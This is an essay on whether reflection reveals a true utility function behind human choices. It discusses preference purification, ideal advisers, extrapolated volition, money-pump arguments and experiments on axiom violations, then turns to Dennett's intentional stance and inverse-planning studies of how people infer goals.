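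Some values may not be numbers. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that our values lie partly in how we divide up the possibilities before we evaluate them. If a guest never thinks of the host's silver as something to steal, theft is not among the options the guest evaluates, so it never receives even a low value.

But if Hayden and Niv are right, a utility function might still describe people's choices. The choices of the woman looking for a flat would fit one as long as her memories stayed the same, even though she computes no values.

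## Whether reflection would reveal a true utility function

People often choose in a hurry, on poor information, or when tired or tempted. Reflection might still reveal settled values, so inconsistent choices and shifting brain signals do not refute the belief in True Values. The idea that reflection would reveal such values is the most serious alternative to Steiner's view. Economists developed one form of it in response to experiments on choice, and philosophers developed others to explain what makes something good for a person.

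### Preference purification

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult when those preferences conflict. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and offered to buy it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that such results show an inconsistency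 but not which answer is mistaken.

Economists often deal with this problem through "preference purification", which means treating the inconsistency as a mistake and trying to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without it. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

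Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious method of purification. They discard choices that people made when something impaired their ability to take in or process information, and keep any preference that is stable across the remaining choices. If those choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked, so it may not produce a complete utility function.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a more ambitious method in 2001. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about gambles with health. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then keeps the utility curve, replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities, and removes the extra weight for losses. If the patient's answers implied a weight of 0.912 for a 99 per cent chance of recovery, the corrected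 model uses 0.99. The resulting utility function satisfies all the axioms.

Some corrections of this kind are easy to accept. Infante and colleagues mention energy suppliers that sell the same product at different tariffs. An economist can reasonably call it a mistake when customers fail to find the cheapest supplier, because the suppliers can be ranked by price, whatever the customers think. There is no such independent ranking of a mug and $5, or of an apple and a chocolate bar.

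### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a human as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. Faults in the shell distort the information that reaches the agent and interfere with its decisions. The economist tries to work out what the agent would have chosen without these faults. But nobody has explained how the agent reasons. Kahneman objected in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

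One possible explanation, drawn from theories that divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, is that the slow system is the rational agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and mainly helps when the fast one has difficulty. We therefore have no particular reason to expect the slow system to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

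Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about a man called Joe, who is choosing between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds all published information. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there is a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, he can apply it. But there may not be one, and then he is left with Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues see no principle of reasoning that he would violate by acting on that inclination.

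If a rational person must have complete preferences, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit. That preference would be new, so Joe could not have had it all along.

Infante and colleagues also criticise the method used for the unconscious patient. It corrects probability weights as if they were false beliefs, but people in these experiments know the probabilities. Someone told by the experimenter that the chance of winning nothing is 1 per cent will say so if asked. The weights describe which gambles people choose, but they don't show that people miscalculated.

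The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, disputed their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also distinguished his view from that of the behavioural economists. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante et al. (2016) acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. Like most philosophers, Hausman takes a preference to be a judgement, so reasoning can expose an inconsistent preference as an error, much as it exposes an inconsistent belief. But he does not claim that sound reasoning always yields a preference.

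A defender of purification could also define Joe's purified preference without an inner agent, as what Joe himself would choose under ideal conditions. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a patient's resting pulse without supposing that there is a second patient inside the first. This answers the charge that purification divides a person in two, but not the argument about SuperReasoner. Even under ideal conditions, Joe might have no settled preference between cake and fruit, whereas a resting heart has a definite rate.

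Infante and colleagues would allow the doctor to use the corrected utility function for another reason, as a convenient simplification of the patient's inconsistent answers. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment may need to assign each job seeker one home, although some have two addresses and others have none. The assignments are partly arbitrary, but the map may still be useful.

### Ideal advisers

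Philosophers have used the idea of an improved self to define what is good for a person. In 1986, Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of him with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation who makes no errors of reasoning. In Railton's theory, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. Lonnie-Plus serves as an adviser because what he wants for himself could be a poor guide to what is good for Lonnie. For example, someone who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but would want his ignorant self to carry one.

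David Lewis's dispositional theory of 1989 relies more on imagination. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker desires to smoke but does not value smoking if he wishes the craving would stop. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis meant imagining it as fully as possible. He left open whether everyone would come to value the same things.

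David Sobel objected in 1994 that no adviser could have all the knowledge such theories require. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But the experience of some lives depends on not knowing what the others are like. A member of a traditional religious community may never have seriously imagined living elsewhere, and an adviser who vividly remembers a hundred other lives can't experience that life as the member does. The adviser could live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and recall them all at the end. But someone who remembered all the lives at once might not be able to judge each one fairly, and the order of the memories might affect the judgment.

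Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A cautious, solitary woman may be unable to appreciate a life of political campaigning unless she becomes bolder and more sociable. By the time she could appreciate every possible life, she might have changed so much that her advice would have no authority for the woman she used to be.

These objections barely weaken Railton's example. Lonnie wants to feel better but lacks a fact about how to do so, and the adviser only has to supply it. Much ordinary reflection is like this. Sobel's and Rosati's cases are harder because learning the information changes the standards a person would use to judge it.

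### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, developed a similar theory called "extrapolated volition". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a reference site, introduces it with the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. Yudkowsky extends this to what a person would decide if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. For example, someone campaigning to outlaw green shoes might stop if they realised how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

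The theory is meant to explain how people can be mistaken about what is right. A pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right, just as a pill that made someone see seven apples would not add an apple to the six on the table. According to Arbital, a question about what is right, like a question about the number of apples, has a fixed answer that people try to work out and sometimes get wrong. For each person at a given moment, the answer is whatever extrapolating that person's mind would produce.

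Unlike counting six apples, which gives six in any order, extrapolating a person's values has a single result only if we specify the procedure completely or if all reasonable procedures agree. Arbital's article mentions some of the decisions involved, such as which parts of a person should control the others and how to distinguish valid arguments from ones that merely change the person's mind. The right pattern of spinning spirals, for example, might change someone's convictions without giving them a reason. Arbital proposes to make this distinction using conditions that the person would endorse. That works if the person's views on what makes a good argument are definite and consistent, but those views may have gaps and conflicts too.

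### Two orders of reflection

The statistician Leonard Savage recorded how he revised his own preferences. In the early 1950s, he considered a version of the Allais gambles with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. Like many people, he preferred a certain $500,000 (Gamble 1) to a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (Gamble 2). He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million (Gamble 4) to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3). Together, these preferences violated his own axioms, so he had to change one of the preferences to satisfy them.

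Savage set out the gambles as 100 numbered tickets and, as independence requires, ignored the 89 on which both gambles in a pair paid the same. Both choices then depended on whether, given the remaining eleven tickets, he would exchange a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, feeling that he had corrected an error.

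Suppose a colleague has the same first reactions and accepts the same axioms, but begins with Gambles 3 and 4. An 11 per cent chance and a 10 per cent chance seem almost the same to her, while one prize is five times the other, so she is confident in preferring Gamble 4. She then applies Savage's reasoning about the tickets and concludes that she was wrong to prefer Gamble 1. We can compare the results by giving nothing a utility of 0 and $2.5 million a utility of 1:

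| | Savage | The colleague |
|---|---|---|
| First reactions | Gambles 1 and 4 | Gambles 1 and 4 |
| Judgement that guides the revision | A certain $500,000 is better than a 10/11 chance of $2.5 million | A 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million is better than an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 |
| Final preferences | Gambles 1 and 3 | Gambles 2 and 4 |
| Utility of $500,000 | More than 10/11 | Less than 10/11 |

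Both now satisfy the axioms for these gambles, so the axioms give neither of them a reason to change again. But if each owned a business that had ten chances in eleven of earning $2.5 million and would otherwise earn nothing, Savage would sell it for $500,000 and the colleague would keep it.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reflection, but they also see no reason to think it led to the uniquely correct answer. Someone who believes in True Values could reply that the two people stopped too early, and that each should also have followed the other's reasoning. That might lead them to agree, or it might leave each with two conflicting lines of thought and no settled way to choose between them. More reflection would then help only if the person had some further standard for choosing, and the same question arises about that standard.

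In his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that ideal-adviser theories can idealise a person in many ways, which may produce different values. We can't choose between them by asking the person's ideal self, because we must already have chosen a way of idealising the person to know what that self would say. Carlsmith still values reflection, but he thinks people sometimes have to decide what to care about because there is no existing answer to discover.

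### Beliefs about one's own values

Reflection often feels like discovery. People say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that an ambition they pursued for years came from other people's expectations. In 2024, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell took such remarks to mean that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them using evidence from reward, which would explain the feeling of discovery.

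In their example, a man tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of them. Hearing that they are healthy raises his opinion again, without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that the thought of any insect in his mouth automatically disgusts him. His disgust is therefore weaker evidence that escamoles conflict with his values, and he partly reverses his judgement.

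Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Suppose that, before he feels any disgust, the man assigns a probability of 1/2 to having an automatic aversion to insects and, independently, 1/2 to escamoles conflicting with his values. Suppose also that either would certainly cause disgust, and nothing else would. The disgust rules out the case in which neither is true, leaving three equally likely cases. Escamoles conflict with his values in two of them, so the probability of a conflict rises to 2/3. If he then learns that he does have the automatic aversion, the probability of a conflict falls back to 1/2.

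This is a plausible account of how people think about their values, but those beliefs may not describe anything real. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about, and leave open when, and how far, anything corresponds to those beliefs. Wentworth compares a person to a program designed to believe that it is watching the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple patterns move across a grid. If someone connects the program to a webcam, it will keep estimating the positions of patterns that are not there.

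Readers questioned whether people were learning about their values. One argued that a man who tries something and is disappointed has learned about the thing he tried, not about his values. Another pointed out that people say they used to care about something and no longer do, which describes changing their values rather than correcting a mistake.

Another objection concerned a man who loves singing but finds it meaningless when he is ill. He may value singing all along, with illness interfering with his rewards, or he may value singing only when he is healthy. Both accounts fit every reward he receives. Wentworth replied that even complete data can leave some uncertainty about a useful quantity. In a statistical model of a gas, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a small uncertainty about the temperature. He also accepted that two people with similar rewards might reach different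 conclusions about their values because they began with different assumptions.

The comparison with temperature works only when the evidence is strong enough to make those assumptions unimportant. With enough particles, almost any reasonable starting assumptions lead to nearly the same temperature. The dispute about the singer is whether the rewards he receives when ill should count as evidence of his values, and recording more rewards will not resolve it.

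### Showing people their own inconsistencies

If inconsistent choices are mistakes by a person's own standards, people should want to correct the ones they notice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 participants, most of them undergraduates. Participants first read six axioms, including transitivity and independence, stated as rules. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, without knowing which lotteries it would apply to. This decision could affect their payment. Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Whenever they broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and their choices side by side and could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing.

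On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each axiom. Only about 10 per cent accepted "control" rules that reversed the axioms, such as choosing C over A for anyone who preferred A to B and B to C, so politeness towards the experimenters does not explain the high acceptance of the axioms. But participants who accepted an axiom did not follow it more often. They violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

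The participants' responses to 468 violations varied greatly between axioms:

| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
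| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining responses were mixed or still inconsistent. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a person who picks one lottery from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. Consistency requires a person to make the same choice whenever they are offered the same pair of lotteries. Branch independence says that when two lotteries share a possible result, replacing that result in both with another shared one should not change which lottery a person prefers. Stochastic dominance says that a person should prefer a lottery that, for every sum of money, gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

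Participants therefore treated many violations as mistakes, especially violations of the simpler rules. The evidence is weaker for independence, a rule that expected utility requires. After about half of the independence violations, participants left the conflict between their choices and the rule unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some were tired or found rules about mixtures of lotteries hard to apply.

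They also ran an online experiment with 500 people, focused on the independence axiom. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom after 31 per cent of violations and gave it up after 24 per cent. For the reversed rule, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this similarity partly to less careful answers online. But if people revise their choices equally often to fit a rule designed to be unappealing, their revisions are poor evidence that the independence axiom expresses their values. People with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to give up the axiom as to change their choices to fit it, while those with lower scores more often changed their choices.

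Later studies disagree about how many violations are mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complex axioms even when someone points them out.

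Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, were concerned that the absurd control rules had made the real axioms look better by comparison. They removed the control rules and showed participants all their choices relevant to an axiom together, including those that did not violate it. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay on the same draw:

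| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 and Lottery 2 each offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent for Lottery 2, so Lottery 1 stochastically dominates Lottery 2. But someone may prefer Lottery 2 to avoid the regret of getting nothing from Lottery 1 on a draw that would have paid €30 with Lottery 2.

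Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the participant later changed the choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it, and as intentional if the participant kept the choices and did not endorse the axiom. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one axiom, 24 per cent made only mistakes and 24 per cent never violated an axiom. The 70 per cent figure is probably higher than it would be for everyday choices, because the researchers selected lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms. But it shows that many people will stand by an inconsistency when they see a reason for it.

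All these experiments gave people only a few minutes to reflect on choices involving small sums of money, which is far from ideal reflection. They also required people to choose between lotteries, so they could not detect gaps in preference. Even when people revise their choices to satisfy an axiom, they may be forming new preferences rather than discovering ones they already had. Savage and his colleague, for example, both revised their choices to satisfy independence, but reached opposite results.

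### Money pumps and coherence

A believer in True Values could argue that reflection must lead to a utility function because anyone without one is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a man with a ticket to Rome prefers Oslo to Rome, Prague to Oslo, and Rome to Prague, and would pay €10 to exchange any ticket for one he prefers. If a travel agent sells him all three exchanges in turn, he ends up with a ticket to Rome again and is €30 poorer.

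The man could protect himself by looking ahead and refusing the first exchange. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a sequence of offers that exploits even someone who looks ahead. In a version with the same trips, the man has no ticket, and the agent makes these offers in order:

1. He can buy Rome for €10 or wait.
2. If he waits, he can have Prague free or wait again.
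3. If he waits again, he can choose between Rome and Oslo, both free.

The man reasons backwards from the last step, where he would choose Oslo over Rome. The second step is therefore a choice between Prague and Oslo, and he would take Prague. The first step is then a choice between Rome for €10 and Prague, so he pays for Rome, even though he could have had it free by waiting twice. This is a strong argument against cyclical preferences, at least for someone who always acts on his preference at each step.

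The same argument is harder to make against gaps in preference. The woman who has no preference between staying in her country and taking a job abroad still prefers the job with an extra €500 a year to the original one. If she holds the offer with the extra €500, she may give it up to stay, since she does not prefer either, and later give up staying for the original job, for the same reason. She would then have lost €500 a year without ever choosing something she liked less than what she had.

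Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replied to such arguments in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023). The theorems that people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function. Showing that everyone else will lose money takes further assumptions about how people make a series of choices. Thornley points out that the woman can avoid the loss, even with a gap in her preferences, by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid job, this policy rules out the original one, so she stays where she is.

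Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He holds that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen. When the woman is choosing between staying and the original job, the better-paid job is no longer available, so having turned it down should make no difference. If she could rationally take the original job in a fresh choice, she can rationally take it now. On this view, incomplete preferences allow her to make a series of rational choices that leaves her worse off, which Gustafsson counts as a reason to think the preferences are irrational.

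Thornley's reply seems stronger for gaps than a similar reply would be for cycles. To protect himself with a policy, the traveller would at some point have to choose a trip he likes less than another on offer. The woman never has to, because she has no preference between staying and the original job, so following the policy only means taking one of two options she finds acceptable. She can also foresee the loss, which gives her a reason to remember what she has turned down. But Gustafsson's principle has some appeal, since people often regret letting past decisions influence them when only the future is at stake.

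One cruder way to avoid a money pump, mentioned by Infante and colleagues, is never to exchange anything. No fixed ranking of the options fits this person's choices, because those choices depend entirely on what the person started with. Avoiding money pumps is therefore not enough to show that someone has a utility function.

Even if Gustafsson is right that the woman must fill the gap in her preferences, his argument does not determine how she should fill it. She could rank staying above both jobs, below both, or between them, and none of these rankings would expose her to a money pump. If her own values do not favour one of them, she would have to make the kind of choice that SuperReasoner faced between cake and fruit, and her resulting utility function would be partly her own invention.

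## How common-sense psychology turns beliefs and desires into predictions

An observer can predict most of the woman's week without knowing how she would rank staying in her country against emigrating. If she has a dentist's appointment at nine on Tuesday and the surgery is half an hour away by bus, she will probably be on a bus by half past eight. This prediction uses one thing she wants, a few things she knows, and the assumption that she will act sensibly. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much such predictions depend on beliefs and desires.

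### The intentional stance step by step

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes this method in detail and compares it with two others. In the "physical stance", we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the forces acting on it, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the "design stance", we assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

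The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers its goals in light of its beliefs.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room could easily count how many wear spectacles and how many wear trousers, but they rarely know the ratio because it doesn't matter to them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett's chapter, gives the example of a group discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. Those who care only about football will learn the score but won't follow the discussion.

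The rule attributes too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because Jones told him it was true, and he knows that Jones is clever and did not mean to deceive him.

In the third step, the observer attributes desires to the agent, starting with those almost everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is a means of satisfying these. More unusual desires need evidence, and the best evidence is often what people say. For example, a diner can tell the waiter that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy, but nobody could guess this from his behaviour.

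The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and weakens the assumption where necessary. In practice, the agent only has to be rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter in the situation. Dennett sets aside the harder question of how to interpret people who are clearly irrational.

The observer treats the agent as rational and asks what it ought to want. These are normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be derived from behaviour alone. A person may still not do what the observer predicts. Dennett contrasts this with saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would stay there, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

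### How few desires a prediction needs

Dennett imagines a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who can predict every movement of matter from physics. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her ask whether her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and tell him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate details such as the car slowing at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

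The human needs only a few facts about what Mr Gardner wants that evening. He wants to get home, give his boss dinner and do as his wife asked. How he would trade his career against his marriage doesn't affect the prediction unless something unusual happens on the way home.

The prediction is also vague, since it does not specify which wine he will buy. Dennett accepts that the method cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or what words a politician will use in a speech. It may still predict that the trader will not buy shares in utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore most of the others. Dennett uses familiar cases like these, rather than counts of successes and failures, as evidence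 that the predictions usually succeed.

Steiner makes a related point with the example of someone who wants to eat a strawberry. People predict what this person will do using one rough, human-scale model that includes the person, the strawberry and the eating. They think of the strawberry as something a person can pick, buy, wash or put in their mouth, not as a collection of molecules, and of eating as something people do for a reason, not as a series of muscle contractions. They don't start with a physical description of the world and then add a rule that one object in it, the person, has desires.

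Steiner connects this with the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of "affordances", the actions that an object makes possible for someone. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may notice how to get past it. Without a model in which doors are for going through, an observer could predict very little from someone's desire to leave a room.

### Inferring goals from actions

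Dennett's four steps go from beliefs and desires to actions. But an observer often sees what someone does before knowing what they want. "Inverse planning" is a mathematical theory of how to reason in the other direction. The observer considers each possible goal, asks how likely someone with that goal would be to act as this person did, and combines the answer with how likely the goal was in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

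P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides the results by their total to get probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a neighbour watches a woman leave her house. She goes to the bakery on 80 per cent of mornings and to the pharmacy on the rest. She can walk through the park or along the main road. Today she takes the main road, which is a detour if she is going to the bakery. The neighbour assumes that she usually chooses the quicker route, and that the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each route, with β = 0.5 per minute of walking.

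| | Bakery | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before she sets off | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Time through the park | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time by the main road | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Probability of taking the main road | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Probability after she takes the main road | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The 0.12 in the table comes from exp(−0.5 × 8) ÷ [exp(−0.5 × 8) + exp(−0.5 × 4)]. One detour raises the probability of the pharmacy from 20 to 60 per cent.

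The neighbour can now predict her next move by averaging over the two goals. Suppose the main road ends at a corner, with the bakery to the left and the pharmacy to the right, and a wrong turn costs four minutes. By the same rule, she will turn the correct way for her goal 88 per cent of the time. The probability that she turns right is therefore

0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.58.

The result depends on how efficient the neighbour thinks she is. If β is 1, so that she cares more about saving time, the detour raises the probability of the pharmacy to 92 per cent. If β is 0, she chooses routes at random, and the probability stays at 20 per cent. The calculation also covers only the two goals the neighbour considered, so it cannot reveal whether she took the main road to the bakery to post a letter.

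### Experiments with mazes and food trucks

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements match such calculations. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible destinations, and read that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. In the first experiment, the film paused and 16 people rated how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien make one or more journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point.

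Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which differed in the kinds of goal they allowed. They also tried a simple shortcut, which assumes that the alien is going wherever its last step pointed. The table gives the correlation between each method and people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
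|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Direction of the last step | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut did almost as well as the best planning model in the first two experiments, because an alien that walks towards something is usually going there. It did worse when the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it and then took a step that could have led to either goal A or goal B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien going to B would have used the gap. The shortcut did not use the earlier part of the path, so it rated the two about equally.

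In the third experiment, people expected the alien to pass through a particular spot again if it had previously gone far out of its way to reach that spot from different starting points. Similarly, if a colleague always goes far out of their way to pass the same shop on the way home, wherever they start, we suspect they have an errand there. We would infer less from one small detour, which could be an accident.

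These are close fits, but no single model did best in all three experiments, and the researchers chose β to match people's ratings. The participants also knew that the dots were supposed to have goals and, in the first two experiments, could see the possible destinations. Because the dots had no real goals, the correlations can measure only how well a theory describes people's judgements, not how often those judgements are right.

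The maze experiments also didn't require people to infer what the alien believed, because it could see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs by hiding part of the scene. A student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, which has two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

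Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. They infer a desire for something that is not in the scene and a false belief that explains why he went to look, though the direction of his steps alone would not suggest either.

The model of the student was a small version of expected utility theory, with a utility for each truck, a small penalty for each step, and a probability for each possible occupant of the hidden spot. Across 73 scenarios, its inferences correlated at 0.91 with the average desire ratings of 16 people and at 0.78 with their belief ratings. When Baker and colleagues removed the student's uncertainty about the far spot, the model could no longer predict the belief ratings at all, and its correlation with the desire ratings fell to 0.72. Removing the penalty for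 walking had similar effects.

A formula based only on the student's movements predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, but did worse on desires, at 0.62. In a second experiment, participants inferred the positions of hidden food carts from a customer's search, and the formula's correlation with their judgments was 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model. The researchers excluded five scenarios from the first experiment because the student's behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent, so the results don't show how people interpret behaviour that seems irrational.

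These experiments support Dennett's account of how people interpret simple actions. They also show that an observer needs only a small utility function. The student's utility function has three numbers for food and one for walking. It ranks only lunches on one campus, and a model for another day could use different numbers.

### The naive utility calculus

The assumption that people weigh what they want against the effort of getting it may appear early in life. Psychologists call it the "naive utility calculus". It treats the utility of an action as the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there:

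U = R − C.

An observer who knows how much effort an action takes can learn something about how much the person wants the result. In a 2015 article, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues described how five-year-olds interpret someone who takes crackers when crackers and cookies are equally easy to reach, but takes cookies when the cookies are easier to reach. The children infer that the person likes crackers more, but not enough to make much extra effort.

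In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) looked for this reasoning in 80 infants. In the first of three experiments, infants watched a cartoon character jump a low barrier to reach a square, but refuse to jump a medium one. The same character jumped the medium barrier to reach a triangle, but refused a high one. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the triangle between 2 and 3. The character should therefore choose the triangle when both are equally easy to reach.

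The infants then saw the character choose between the two on level ground. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. On average, they looked for 28 seconds when the character chose the square and 22 seconds when it chose the triangle. In the other experiments, the character climbed ramps of different steepness or jumped across gaps of different widths, so that infants could not simply be responding to the height of a jump or the length of a path. They again looked longer when the character chose the less valuable goal.

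Liu and colleagues conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost and compare it with reward, which would explain why three such different displays produced the same result. But the experiments had only 24, 24 and 32 infants, and the statistical evidence in each was only moderately strong (p-values between 0.015 and 0.019). Looking time shows that infants distinguished the two choices, but not what calculation, if any, they used to do so.

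Some of the same researchers later found a similar pattern in infants aged 12 to 15 months. In those experiments, deeper trenches made a fall more dangerous without making the jump harder. Replication by other laboratories would be stronger evidence. In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported that a 37-laboratory project had failed to reproduce a well-known finding that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. The case for the naive utility calculus is therefore stronger for older children and adults than for infants.

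### Using one's own mind as the model

We may be able to predict other people without a theory of how minds work. In 1986, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed that we imagine ourselves in the other person's position and see what we would decide. Alvin Goldman later developed this idea, called simulation. On his account, we pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, use our own decision-making process to reach a decision, and attribute that decision to them instead of acting on it.

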